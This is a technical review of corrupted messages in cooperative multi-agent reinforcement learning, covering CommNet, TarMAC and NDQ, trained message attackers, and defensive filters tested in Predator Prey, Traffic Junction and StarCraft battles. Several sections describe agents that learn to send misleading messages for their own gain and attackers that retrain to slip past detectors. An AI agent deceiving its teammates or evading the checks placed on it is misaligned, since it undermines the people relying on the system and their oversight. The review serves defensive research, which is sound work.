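# Detecting and reconstructing corrupted messages in multi-agent reinforcement learning

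## What messages do cooperating agents learn to send, and how can they be corrupted?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, often discounted so that later rewards count for slightly less. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment. In the fully cooperative case, every agent receives the same reward regardless of its contribution.

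A cooperating agent usually sees only part of its environment, as when a car near a junction can't see the traffic around the corner. Designers therefore often let agents send each other messages, which are vectors of numbers whose meaning nobody fixes in advance. Training shapes the messages and actions together, so messages come to carry whatever information has raised the team's reward. Because agents act on the messages they receive, one faulty or hostile agent can mislead the rest. To counter this, researchers have trained message filters that detect abnormal messages and replace them with substitutes. The literature is small, and its experiments use simulated games, mostly with a handful of agents.

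### The communication model

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process with communication. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, use it to define both their attack and their defence. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, which no agent sees in full. Agent $i$ receives a partial observation and keeps a history $\tau_i$ of what it has observed and done. It holds two policies:

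- an action policy $p_i(a_i \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in})$, which gives the probability of each action;
- a message policy $v_i(m_i^{out} \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in})$, which produces the agent's outgoing message.

A communication protocol $C$ combines the messages from all agents into a single incoming message $m_i^{in}$, on which agent $i$ acts. The joint action then moves the environment to a new state and yields one reward for the whole team. The team aims to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

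Most of these systems use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm has access to every agent's history and often to the true state. During execution, each agent has only its own history and incoming messages. Many agents compute a Q-value for each action, which is an estimate of the return after taking that action, and choose the action with the highest Q-value. A corrupted message harms such an agent only if it changes which action that is.

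### How CommNet, TarMAC and NDQ combine messages

The experiments on corrupted messages mostly attack systems that already existed, and these differ in how much weight a single sender carries.

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced CommNet, the simplest of them. Each agent's network holds a hidden vector $h_j$, its working summary of the situation, and broadcasts it. Receiver $j$ gets the average of the others' vectors:

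$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}$$

Here $J$ is the number of agents. The network then computes a new hidden vector from $h_j$ and $c_j$, and may repeat the exchange before it outputs an action. Every operation in the channel is differentiable, so backpropagation (the standard method for computing how each weight contributed to an error) passes from the receiver's action back into the sender's network, which learns what to send. In one test game, the program drew five agents from a pool of 500, and each had to pull a different lever while knowing only its own identity number. Agents with CommNet, trained by reinforcement learning, pulled 94% distinct levers, against 59% for agents without a channel. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues examined the messages in a traffic game, they found a few distinct clusters and many vectors close to zero, so agents sent almost nothing most of the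 time.

Averaging dilutes a bad message. If an attacker shifts one sender's vector by $\delta$, the receiver's average moves by $\delta/(J-1)$, which is half of $\delta$ in a team of three and a nineteenth in a team of twenty. But the formula doesn't limit the size of $\delta$, so an attacker can make up for the dilution with a larger shift.

TarMAC replaces the plain average with a weighted one. In the design of Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, each message has two parts, a signature $k_i$ that encodes which kind of receiver the message suits and a value $v_i$ that holds the content. The receiver computes a query vector $q_j$ from its own hidden state and scores each message by how well query and signature match:

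$$\alpha_{ji} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji} v_i$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $d_k$ is the length of the signature. Receivers get the result one step after the senders broadcast. In a navigation game, an agent whose goal was a blue patch began to give weight to a teammate's messages when that teammate passed over blue. An attacker who controls the whole message also controls its signature, and can therefore raise the weight that receivers give the message.

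NDQ, short for nearly decomposable Q-functions, aims at few messages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization*, let agents act on their own most of the time and send something only when it helps. The message $m_{ij}$ from agent $i$ to agent $j$ is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution whose mean an encoder network computes from the sender's history. Training maximises

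$$\sum_j \left[\, I(A_j; M_{ij} \mid T_j, M_{(-i)j}) - \beta H(M_{ij}) \,\right]$$

The first term is mutual information, which measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about the receiver's choice of action $A_j$, given the receiver's own history $T_j$ and the messages it gets from everyone else. The second is the entropy of the message, roughly how much it varies, weighted by $\beta$. Together the terms push the useless entries of a message towards zero, and at run time the sender drops every entry whose mean is near zero. On a set of StarCraft battles, Wang and colleagues could cut more than 80% of the communication without loss of performance. The objective is designed to keep only information that the receiver lacks and that no teammate supplies, so a false message is harmful and the true information is hard to replace.

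### The test games

Xue and colleagues tested each system in a game similar to the one its inventors had used, and the same games appear in later sections.

Xue and colleagues ran CommNet on Predator Prey, a game in which three predators try to catch six prey on a 7 × 7 grid. Each predator sees the 3 × 3 block of cells around it and can move, stay still or attempt a catch. The prey move at random. A catch earns the team 10 points but succeeds only if at least two nearby predators attempt it at the same time. The penalty for a failed attempt is zero in the easier version ($p = 0$) and half a point in the harder one ($p = -0.5$). An episode ends after 60 steps or when no prey remain.

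Sukhbaatar and colleagues devised Traffic Junction, in which cars follow fixed routes through crossings. Each car can only advance or brake, sees the 3 × 3 block around it, and can send messages to other cars. The penalty for a collision is 10 points. At every step, each car also loses 0.01 points for each step since it entered, which discourages jams. In the original version, an episode lasts 40 steps and fails if any cars collide. With the best network type, CommNet failed in 1.6% of episodes, compared with 9.4% for cars without a communication channel. Xue and colleagues used TarMAC to control the cars in two modes. The easy mode has one junction of two one-way roads on a 7 × 7 grid and at most five cars. The hard mode has four junctions of two-way roads on an 18 × 18 grid and at most twenty cars.

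The NDQ experiments used battles from StarCraft II, a strategy video game. A separate learning agent controls each friendly unit, and the game's built-in program, on its hard setting, controls the enemy. The agents are rewarded for the damage they deal, and the usual measure of performance is the share of battles won.

- On the map 3bane_vs_hM, three Banelings (units that explode on contact) face a Hydralisk and a Medivac that heals it. The three explosions together are just enough to kill the Hydralisk, so the Banelings must strike before the Medivac can restore its health.
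- On 1o_2r_vs_4r, an Overseer and two Roaches face four Reapers. Both groups start at random points, and only the Overseer can find the Reapers. The Roaches depend on its messages to know where to go.

Two further maps, 4bane_vs_hM and 1o_3r_vs_4r, add one friendly unit each and serve for tests with two attackers.

### What an attacker controls and knows

An attacker may control one team member's outgoing messages but not its actions. Every agent that listens to this compromised agent then receives corrupted input, while the compromised agent moves and fights as before. An attacker may instead control a communication link. The sender is then uncompromised, and the other receivers may get its clean message, meaning the message its trained policy produced. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies attacks of this sort, in which the attacker intercepts and alters messages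 on their way to a single victim, and distinguishes them from attacks that inject new messages. An attacker who also controls a member's actions can do harm through the environment, for instance by leaving a post or blocking a road. Xue and colleagues exclude attacks that work through behaviour alone, arguing that these tend to look bizarre and are easy to spot.

Attackers differ in knowledge as much as in access. A white-box attacker has a full copy of the policies and can compute how each number in a message would change the victim's Q-values. A black-box attacker has no such copy. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, apply black-box attacks to the learned policies of robot teams. Xue and colleagues also assume a black box, but their attacker learns by playing many episodes with the victim team and needs the team's reward at every step.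 Someone who only intercepts radio messages for a few hours would not have that access. Attackers also differ in what they know about the defence. One may know nothing about the detector, the part of a filter that flags abnormal messages, while another may retrain against it, which is a much harder test for the filter.

### Misleading messages from self-interest

Corrupted messages can arise without anyone designing an attack. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a cooperative team that communicated over a graph neural network, in which each agent exchanges vectors with neighbours within a set distance. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one and trained it to maximise only its own reward, while keeping the other agents' policies fixed.

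The mechanism is in the training rule. An ordinary policy gradient changes an agent's network so that its own rewarding actions become more likely. Blumenkamp and Prorok's version adds up the effect over the actions of all agents:

$$g^n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\, A^n(s)\right]$$

Here $\theta^n$ are the weights of the self-interested agent $n$, $\pi^j(a^j \mid z)$ is the probability that agent $j$ takes its action given the agents' observations $z$, and $A^n$ measures how much better things went for agent $n$ than expected. Teammates' actions depend on agent $n$'s messages, so the gradient passes through the teammates' action probabilities to the weights that produce those messages. The update makes agent $n$ more likely to send messages that lead teammates to act to its advantage, although the rule contains no term for deception.

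The experiments used three grid worlds. In two of them, six agents earn points for entering cells that no agent has visited yet. In the third, sixteen agents must reach assigned goals without sharing a cell. The table gives average return per agent.

| Task | Cooperative team before | Cooperative agents, with the newcomer sending messages | Newcomer, sending messages | Newcomer, no messages | Cooperative agents after retraining |
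|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 45.6 | 103.7 | 45.5 | 60.8 |
| Coverage, split map | 52.9 | 34.8 | 90.9 | 27.6 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 8.9 | 37.7 | 17.8 | 27.1 |

The communication channel accounts for most of this. With it, the self-interested agent gained between 112% and 229%. Without it, the cooperative agents lost far less (on the first coverage task their return fell only to 58.6). To see what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to recover a sender's observation from its message. The maps recovered from cooperative agents' messages were accurate, but those from the self-interested agent's messages showed false coverage, and its teammates' internal estimates of which cells remained were wrong as a result. The effect requires something to compete over, since the messages made no difference on a map where the agents shared no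 space.

When the cooperative agents resumed training alongside the misleading newcomer, they recovered most of their return and the newcomer lost its advantage. But a team already in use may have no chance to retrain this way.

### A trained attacker

Xue and colleagues describe the work of Blumenkamp and Prorok as an attack by random noise. The description is wrong, since the messages came out of training, but Xue and colleagues do go further in one respect: their attacker has the sole purpose of lowering the team's return. They first train a team, then pick one member at random as the compromised agent. It keeps its original action policy and message policy and gains a third, adversarial policy, which produces a perturbation $\delta$. The message that goes out is either a sum or a blend:

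$$m^{adv} = m^{out} + \delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad m^{adv} = (1-\omega)\,m^{out} + \omega\,\delta$$

where $m^{out}$ is the clean message and $\omega$ sets the share of the perturbation. The value of $\delta$ is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with fixed spread. A small network of three layers computes its centre from the compromised agent's history, the messages it has received and the message it was about to send. The honest agents do not know who is compromised. If there are several compromised agents, they do not coordinate with each other.

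Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, trains this network. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that improves a policy in small, bounded steps. The attacker's reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed. After a batch of play, a second network $V$ estimates how well the attacker can expect to do from each situation, and the advantage of a perturbation is $A = -r + V(e') - V(e)$, where $e$ and $e'$ are the attacker's inputs before and after the step. A positive advantage means that the team fared worse than expected, and training then makes that perturbation more probable. PPO tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a perturbation's new probability and its old one, and gives no further credit once $\rho$ leaves a band around 1, so a lucky batch cannot drag the policy far. The full objective, which training maximises, is

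$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[(m^{out} - m^{adv})^2\right]$$

The last term penalizes distance from the clean message to make detection harder. The penalty looks light, with $\alpha = 0.001$. In the one battle that Xue and colleagues examine message by message, the corrupted messages differ plainly from the originals, so they may have been fairly easy for a detector trained on this attacker to catch. In the same battle, corrupting one Baneling's messages changed the action with the highest Q-value for another Baneling to a worse one.

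With no defence in place, the attacker cut CommNet's return on Predator Prey by 40% when failed catches carried no penalty and by 33% when they carried a half-point penalty. Larger drops may have been possible, because Xue and colleagues stopped training the attacker once the return had dropped to preset values (23 and 20). TarMAC's success rate on the easy Traffic Junction fell from 99.9% to 87.2%. On the hard one it fell from 94.9% to 88.75%, but the 95% confidence interval over five training runs is ±7.29 points, which includes the rate without an attack. The hard mode also has up to twenty cars, so a single bad sender contributes only a small share of the messages. NDQ's win rate dropped sharply on both StarCraft maps.

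Random noise did little damage by comparison. At the start of the attacker's training, its perturbations were close to random, and CommNet's return showed no obvious decrease. This is weak evidence about noise, because it comes from the early part of a training curve on one system, and Xue and colleagues did not vary the size of the noise. But it agrees with the rest of their results, where the damage came only as the attacker learned which perturbations changed a receiver's choice.

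### Attacks in 2026

In recent work, Standen and colleagues assume the strongest kind of attacker, with full knowledge of the policies, and ask which messages to alter, which agent to target and when. Their attacker uses gradients to find the messages to which the victim's decision is most sensitive and, unlike Xue and colleagues' attacker, needs no training. They tested the method on navigation, Predator Prey and Traffic Junction games with three to twenty agents, and it improved on earlier ways of making these choices in only half of thirty scenarios.

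The attacks badly hurt teams that shared their raw observations, especially in the large Traffic Junction. They did much less harm in Predator Prey and Traffic Junction to teams that had learned to send symbols from a small fixed set. In Predator Prey and the small Traffic Junction, the attacks delayed these teams and so lowered their reward, but no attack significantly changed how many prey they caught or how often their cars collided. In a few cases the attack raised the team's reward. Standen and colleagues attribute this to teams having settled on a mediocre strategy, so that a forced change of action happened to be an improvement. None of the teams they attacked had a defense.

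## How does a message filter learn to detect and repair bad messages?

Agents that learn to communicate in simulation receive only uncorrupted messages during training, so they don't learn to discount corrupted ones. Xue and colleagues added a message filter to teams that had already finished training. The filter consists of two small neural networks. A detector estimates which messages are abnormal, and a reconstructor produces a substitute for any message the detector flags. The agents' policies don't change, so in principle an operator could add a filter to an existing team without retraining the agents.

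### One step through the filter

The filter acts just before the communication protocol combines the outgoing messages:

1. Every agent sends its message. The compromised agent's message includes the attacker's perturbation.
2. The detector reads the outgoing messages and outputs probabilities that they need repair.
3. The filter makes a random draw from these probabilities, which settles which message it treats as abnormal.
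4. The reconstructor takes the flagged message as its only input and outputs a substitute of the same length.
5. The protocol combines the substitute with the untouched messages in its usual way, for example by averaging them in CommNet, and the receivers act on the result.

The random draw has two possible readings. Xue and colleagues describe the detector's output as the probability that each message needs repair, which suggests a separate yes-or-no draw for each sender. But their formula uses a single categorical distribution, which picks one option from a list, and their training labels mark only one sender as bad. Taken literally, the formula makes the filter flag one sender at every step. This makes little difference when exactly one agent is compromised, as in the main experiments. It matters much more when two agents are compromised, or when every agent is honest and the filter would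 raise a false alarm at every step.

Because of the random draw, even a good detector will also sometimes let a bad message through. If the detector gives the compromised sender a probability of 0.9 at every step, and the filter still draws at random after training, it will miss that sender about six times in a 60-step episode of Predator Prey.

Neither network has a memory. The detector's only input is the current messages, so it checks a sender no more closely after flagging it ten times in a row. This wastes information, since the same agent stays compromised from one step to the next.

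### A repair in numbers

In this example with invented numbers, three agents communicate through CommNet, and each message has two entries. The compromised agent's clean message is (0.8, −0.2), and the attacker changes it to (−0.4, 0.9). The squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between entries, is 1.2² + 1.1² = 2.65. The detector flags the message and the reconstructor changes it to (0.6, −0.1), which reduces the squared error to 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05.

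The receiver doesn't see this message on its own. If the other sender is honest and sends (0.2, 0.4), the receiver gets the average of the two:

| | Message from the compromised agent | Average at the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | (0.8, −0.2) | (0.5, 0.1) |
| Attack, no filter | (−0.4, 0.9) | (−0.1, 0.65) |
| Attack, message repaired | (0.6, −0.1) | (0.4, 0.15) |

Suppose the receiver is a predator choosing whether to catch or wait. With the clean average, its Q-values are 4.0 for catching and 3.1 for waiting. The corrupted average changes them to 2.6 and 3.3, so the predator waits and its teammate's attempt fails. After the repair, they are 3.8 and 3.2. These differ from the original Q-values, but catching again has the higher value, so the predator chooses correctly.

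Xue and colleagues give an example of this from the StarCraft battle with three Banelings, where each message has three entries and each unit has eight possible actions. After the repair, the honest Banelings' Q-values ranked the actions in the same order as without an attack. The repaired message didn't have to match the original exactly, because NDQ samples its messages at random and the receivers were used to some variation. In this battle, the entries had a standard deviation of 1 around means ranging from about −3 to −13.

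### The training objective

To train the filter, Xue and colleagues maximise a sum of three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right] + \beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{y} \cdot \log \pi_d(\cdot \mid m)\right] - \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{m} - g_r(\dot{m}))^2\right]$$

Here $m$ denotes the senders' messages, $\pi_d$ the detector, $g_r$ the reconstructor, $\dot m$ the flagged message, $\hat m$ its clean version and $\hat y$ the true label.

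**Team return.** The first term has the same form as the PPO term in the attacker's objective, but the team's reward is not negated, and $\rho$ and $A$ refer to the detector's draws. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the value Xue and colleagues used, a draw that had a probability of 0.4 earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.6.

The detector is trained with PPO because backpropagation cannot pass through a random draw. PPO requires only the probability of the draw and the reward that followed.

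Team return alone is a weak training signal for the detector, because it also depends on the prey's random moves and every other agent's choices, and a wrong flag may not hurt the team until several steps later. Xue and colleagues worried that the detector would explore the large space of messages without guidance and settle on a mediocre rule, so they added a classification term based on the true identity of the compromised sender. The label $\hat y$ is 1 for that sender and 0 for everyone else, so the term reduces to the logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the right sender. The logarithm rises from −0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to −0.11 at 0.9, so maximizing it pushes the probability up.

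The last term is the squared error between the reconstructor's output and the clean message. It is the only term that trains the reconstructor, since the other two depend only on the detector's weights. Team return therefore affects which messages the filter flags but has no direct effect on how it repairs them. This is a weakness because squared error treats all entries of a message alike, while a receiver may ignore a large error in one entry and change its action after a small error in another.

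Both weights, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, are 0.001. Team return therefore probably affects the detector far more than the labels do, since a single catch in Predator Prey earns 10 points. But the labels are always correct, so they can still help if the return is noisy. Xue and colleagues' ablations, which remove or replace parts of the filter, do not include a run without labels, so it is unclear how much the detector depends on them. This matters because true labels are hard to get outside a simulation.

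### Why the reconstructor also trains on honest messages

The detector will make mistakes, so the reconstructor will sometimes receive an honest message. In the earlier example, the detector might wrongly flag the honest sender's (0.2, 0.4). A reconstructor trained only on corrupted messages might have learned to undo the attacker's usual shift of (−1.2, 1.1). It would subtract that shift and output (1.4, −0.7), giving a squared error of 2.65, the same as the error from the attack itself.

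To prevent this, Xue and colleagues also train the reconstructor on honest messages, with the message itself as the target, so it should return them almost unchanged. An output of (0.25, 0.35) would have a squared error of only 0.005, and the false alarm would do almost no harm.

A miss is worse than a false alarm because the corrupted message, here (−0.4, 0.9), isn't reconstructed and the receiver gets the full effect of the attack. If the filter flags exactly one message per step, a wrong choice during an attack is both a false alarm and a miss, since the filter repairs an honest message unnecessarily and passes the corrupted one unchanged.

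Training on honest messages has a cost, though. The reconstructor isn't told whether the vector in front of it is honest or corrupted, and the same vector could be either. The output that minimises squared error is the average of all the clean messages that could lie behind the received vector $x$, weighted by how often each one does:

$$g^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{m} \mid \dot{m} = x\right]$$

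Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the vector (−0.4, 0.9) is a corrupted version of (0.8, −0.2) in three quarters of the training cases and an honest message in the rest. The output with the lowest expected squared error is then (0.5, 0.075). Its squared error is about 0.17 if the message was corrupted and about 1.49 if it was honest. So a reconstructor can repair corrupted messages and leave honest ones alone only if the two kinds look different. They seem to have done so at least in the one battle that Xue and colleagues examined message by message. An attacker that stayed within the range of honest messages would make both detection and reconstruction harder.

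### Repair depends on what is left of the message

The reconstructor has to work out the clean message from the corrupted one. How well it can do so depends on how the attacker altered it. If the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, then the clean message is the received message minus $\delta$, and the reconstructor has to guess $\delta$. If the attacker blends the clean message with $\delta$ and gives $\delta$ a share of $\omega$, the clean message is

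$$m^{out} = \frac{m^{adv} - \omega\,\delta}{1-\omega}$$

An error of $e$ in the guess for $\delta$ then becomes an error of $\omega e/(1-\omega)$ in the repaired message. The error stays the same size at $\omega = 0.5$ and becomes nine times as large at $\omega = 0.9$. At $\omega = 1$ none of the clean message is left to recover, so the reconstructor can do no better than output a typical message.

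A frozen attacker makes this guess easier because its perturbations follow one fixed rule. But part of each perturbation is random, and the rest depends on the compromised agent's history, which the reconstructor doesn't receive. The reconstructor also doesn't receive the other senders' messages or the receiver's observations, so it can only repair the message it is given. A module that predicts the message from the receiver's own information would not depend on what the attacker left intact.

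### Results against a frozen attacker

In each experiment, Xue and colleagues first trained a team, then trained an attacker against the undefended team. They then froze the attacker and trained the filter with that attacker active inside the team. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals.

The results for TarMAC on Traffic Junction are the only ones with exact figures for all three conditions. The table gives the success rates.

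| Mode | No attack | Attack, no filter | Attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 87.2 ± 4.68% | 96.41 ± 1.38% |
| Hard | 94.9 ± 0.2% | 88.75 ± 7.29% | 93.23 ± 8.11% |

On the easy mode, the filter recovered nearly three quarters of the loss, and the intervals with and without it don't overlap. The cars still failed in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 0.1% before the attack. On the hard mode, the average also rose by nearly three quarters of the loss, but this is weak evidence that the filter helped. The five runs with the filter differed so widely that their interval extends from about 85% to above 100%, which is impossible for a success rate. It covers about three quarters of the interval for the attacked team without the filter. The attack also had no clear effect on this mode, so there was no clear damage to repair.

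The result for CommNet on Predator Prey looks better. As the filter trained, the return rose steadily from 23 in the easier version and 20 in the harder one. It levelled off at what Xue and colleagues describe as the same values as without an attack (about 38 and 30, judging by how far the attack lowered the return). But they had stopped training the attacker early, so the filter may not have faced the strongest attacker this method could produce.

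NDQ recovered less convincingly. Its win rate settled at around 60% in the battle with three Banelings and around 55% in the battle where an Overseer guides two Roaches. Xue and colleagues show the best unattacked performance as a line in their graphs but give no figure for it, so it's hard to say exactly how much of the lost performance the filter restored.

In the Baneling battle, the win rate also collapsed early in the filter's training, then rose quickly. Xue and colleagues attribute the collapse to the detector trying out different choices. Such a collapse does no harm in a simulation, but it suggests that nobody should train this kind of filter on a team already doing real work.

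The results describe the team's performance, which doesn't show whether the remaining losses came from missed corruptions, false alarms or poor repairs. They also cover only teams under attack, so they don't show whether and how much the filter hurts performance when every agent is honest. This omission is important because most teams would have only honest agents most of the time.

There also seems to be no public code for the filter and no independent replication, although Xue and colleagues first posted the paper in August 2021 and revised it in January 2022. The paper describes the networks in enough detail for someone to attempt a replication. The detector and the reconstructor each have three layers of 64 units, like the attacker's network, and all three networks use a learning rate of 0.001.

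### Does the filter need both parts?

Xue and colleagues tested this with two ablations, each on one game per communication system. In one, they kept the detector but replaced every flagged message with a random one. This did not defend the team effectively, especially in the Baneling battle and the hard Traffic Junction.

A random vector is a weak baseline for the reconstructor, however, because it is itself a corrupted message. A receiver might do better if the protocol dropped the flagged message or replaced it with zeros. This would seem to suit CommNet, whose agents learned to send vectors near zero most of the time. The ablation included neither option. The result on the hard Traffic Junction is also difficult to interpret because runs on that mode varied widely.

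The other ablation kept the reconstructor but removed the detector, so the filter chose at random which messages to repair. The defence became unreliable, most clearly in the Predator Prey game with a penalty for failed catches.

Xue and colleagues take this as evidence that the reconstructor needs the detector, but random choice mainly adds misses. If the filter picks one of three senders at random, the corrupted message goes through unrepaired two times out of three, however good the reconstructor is. A more informative test would send every message through the reconstructor. It was trained to leave honest messages unchanged, so it might defend the team without a detector. Comparing its performance with that of the full filter would show how much the detector adds. The test would also show whether the reconstructor tends to distort honest messages.

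### Two compromised agents

Xue and colleagues formulated the problem with a single compromised agent and left larger numbers to future work, but they also ran experiments with two compromised agents picked at random. In most of the games, a filter trained against a changing set of attackers earned the team a higher return than one trained against a single frozen attacker. The comparison doesn't show how much damage two attackers did or how much of it either filter repaired.

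Two attackers should be harder to filter out than one. Two compromised agents leave only one honest sender in a team of three predators, and they make up half the team on the StarCraft maps with four friendly units. The detector can't assume that the message that differs from the rest is corrupted, because it may be the honest one. The two attackers don't coordinate, which probably helps the filter, because coordinated attackers could send messages that agree with each other. If the filter flags only one message per step, it can repair at most one of the two corrupted messages in that step.

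### What the filter takes for granted

Training the filter requires knowing which sender is compromised and what that sender would otherwise have sent. Designers have this information in simulation because they run the attacker and can record each message before and after the perturbation. Neither piece of information is available in a working team. If a robot's radio develops a fault, there is usually no record of the message it should have sent. The designers must therefore train the filter in simulation against attacks they have thought of, and hope that real faults and attackers resemble them.

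The experiments don't test that resemblance, because the filter met the same frozen attacker in training and in evaluation. High scores show that the filter learned to deal with this attacker, but not whether it learned to recognise corrupted messages in general or only patterns specific to this attacker. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, object that learned filters of this kind have no guarantee of robustness, especially against adaptive attacks. Xue and colleagues accept the point about adaptation, and found that an attacker who retrains against the filter can lower the win rate again.

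The filter must also be out of the attacker's reach. It works inside the communication protocol, so an attacker can bypass it by altering a message after filtering, on its way to one receiver. Each receiver could run its own copy of the filter to prevent this, but then the compromised agent would also have a copy, and whoever controls that agent could use it to practise getting messages past the filter.

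Finally, the filter has no information about the situation beyond the messages themselves. Suppose the Overseer sees the enemy in the north and the attacker makes it send the message it would normally send for an enemy in the south. Every number in that message is ordinary, so the detector could notice the change only if other messages contradicted it. The Roaches' messages are unlikely to, because the Roaches depend on the Overseer to know where the enemy is. A receiver that could see the north would have some evidence, but the filter would not use it. The reliability estimator in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) does use such evidence, since it takes the receiver's hidden state and observation as input along with each message. It also trains on labelled messages, but the label depends on whether the message favours the best action, not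 on whether someone altered it.

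## What can a receiver check a message against?

The two-stage filter of Xue and colleagues learns from labelled attacks what a corrupted message looks like. Other researchers have tried comparing a message with the reports of nearby agents, the best action open to the receiver, the actions that other senders' messages suggest, or the sender's behaviour over many steps. Their methods reduce a bad message's influence, drop it or flag its sender, but none of them rebuilds it.

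### Agreement with neighbouring agents

Two drones flying side by side photograph overlapping ground, so their reports should be consistent if both are honest. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) uses this expected consistency to give each incoming message a weight between 0 and 1. Each message is a compressed description of its sender's observation. All honest agents use the same encoder, and each receiver knows its neighbours' relative positions.

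The sender compresses its observation with a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns the observation into a Gaussian distribution over a short vector $z$, with a mean and a standard deviation for each entry. The decoder is trained to rebuild the observation from a random draw of $z$. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for distributions that differ from a common reference distribution, the prior. The sender transmits the means and standard deviations, so the receiver also gets a measure of how precise the description is.

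An ordinary variational autoencoder treats each observation as unrelated to the others. Mitchell and colleagues replaced its prior with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Here the function assigns a vector $z$ to every position in the world, and the vectors for any group of agents have a joint Gaussian distribution. Another neural network uses the agents' relative positions to compute how strongly their vectors should correlate.

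In an example with invented numbers, each message has a single entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two agents are so close together that their entries have a correlation of 0.9. The receiver's own entry is 1.0. If its neighbour sends 0.8, the pair is about three times as probable under the joint distribution as it would be if the entries were independent. If the neighbour sends −1.0, the pair is about 3,500 times less probable than it would be if they were independent. On its own, −1.0 is as probable as 1.0, so the receiver can tell that it is suspect only by comparing it with its own entry.

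The filter makes this comparison for every neighbour at once, under three hypotheses about each agent:

- **Truth.** The agent's vector correlates with its neighbours' vectors as their positions predict.
- **Plausible lie.** The vector describes a scene that could occur in this world but is unrelated to the agent's surroundings.
- **Implausible lie.** The vector could lie anywhere, including far outside the range of real scenes.

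A combined hypothesis $h$ assigns one of the three to each agent in the neighbourhood. The filter scores it by how far the distribution $Q$ contained in the messages lies from the distribution $P$ that $h$ predicts at positions $X$:

$$\log P(O \mid X, h) \approx -D_{KL}\big(Q(Z \mid O)\,\|\,P(Z \mid X, h)\big) + \text{constant}$$

Here $O$ stands for the observations behind the messages and $Z$ for the agents' vectors. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how much one distribution differs from another. Bayes' theorem combines these scores with prior probabilities for truth and lies. The weight of agent $j$'s message is the total probability of the combined hypotheses in which $j$ is truthful. In the example, with prior odds of nine to one for the truth and no implausible lies, the neighbour's message gets a weight of about 0.97 if it is 0.8 and less than 0.003 if it is −1.0.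 The receiver multiplies each message by its weight before adding them up.

The number of combinations depends on how many liars the filter allows for. With six agents and at most one liar, there are 13, and with eight agents and up to three liars, there are 577.

Mitchell and colleagues trained all this using only honest observations and the positions where agents made them. They didn't need examples of attacks, which is the main practical advantage over a filter trained on labels. They did have to choose how strict the filter should be, and in their first experiment they chose the setting that gave honest agents an average weight of 0.9.

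The tests used up to four types of attacker. A faulty agent sends wrong messages with no aim. A naive attacker trains against an undefended team. A cautious attacker expects some filter but doesn't know which, so it keeps its messages within the normal range. An omniscient attacker trains against the filter in use.

In the first experiment, six agents each saw a 9 × 9 patch of a 32 × 32 picture and had to decide whether the picture showed an aeroplane or a car. At most one agent was an attacker. Mitchell and colleagues compared their filter with two simpler ones that ignore the relation between neighbours. The size limit discards any message whose entries are too large, and the plausibility check tests whether a message looks normal on its own. The table gives the share of pictures that the honest agents classified correctly; guessing would give about 0.5. Some cells are empty because some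 attacker types are the same for the simpler filters.

| | All honest | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.502 | 0.549 | |
| Size limit | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.563 | |
| Plausibility check | 0.745 | 0.727 | 0.733 | | 0.540 |
| Gaussian-process filter | 0.762 | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.735 | 0.635 |

Any of the three filters stops the naive attacker, whose messages are extreme. The comparison with neighbours is useful against the cautious attacker, which evades the size limit completely. It helps less against the omniscient attacker, whose messages raised the agents' classification loss by 34% without the filter and 29% with it, relative to no attack. The filter therefore removed only about 15% of the added loss.

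The filter also needs an estimate of the number of attackers, and guessing too low reduced accuracy much more than guessing too high. With eight agents and two cautious attackers, accuracy was 0.748 when the filter allowed for two attackers and 0.578 when it allowed for one. With one attacker, accuracy was 0.768 when the filter allowed for one and 0.751 when it allowed for three.

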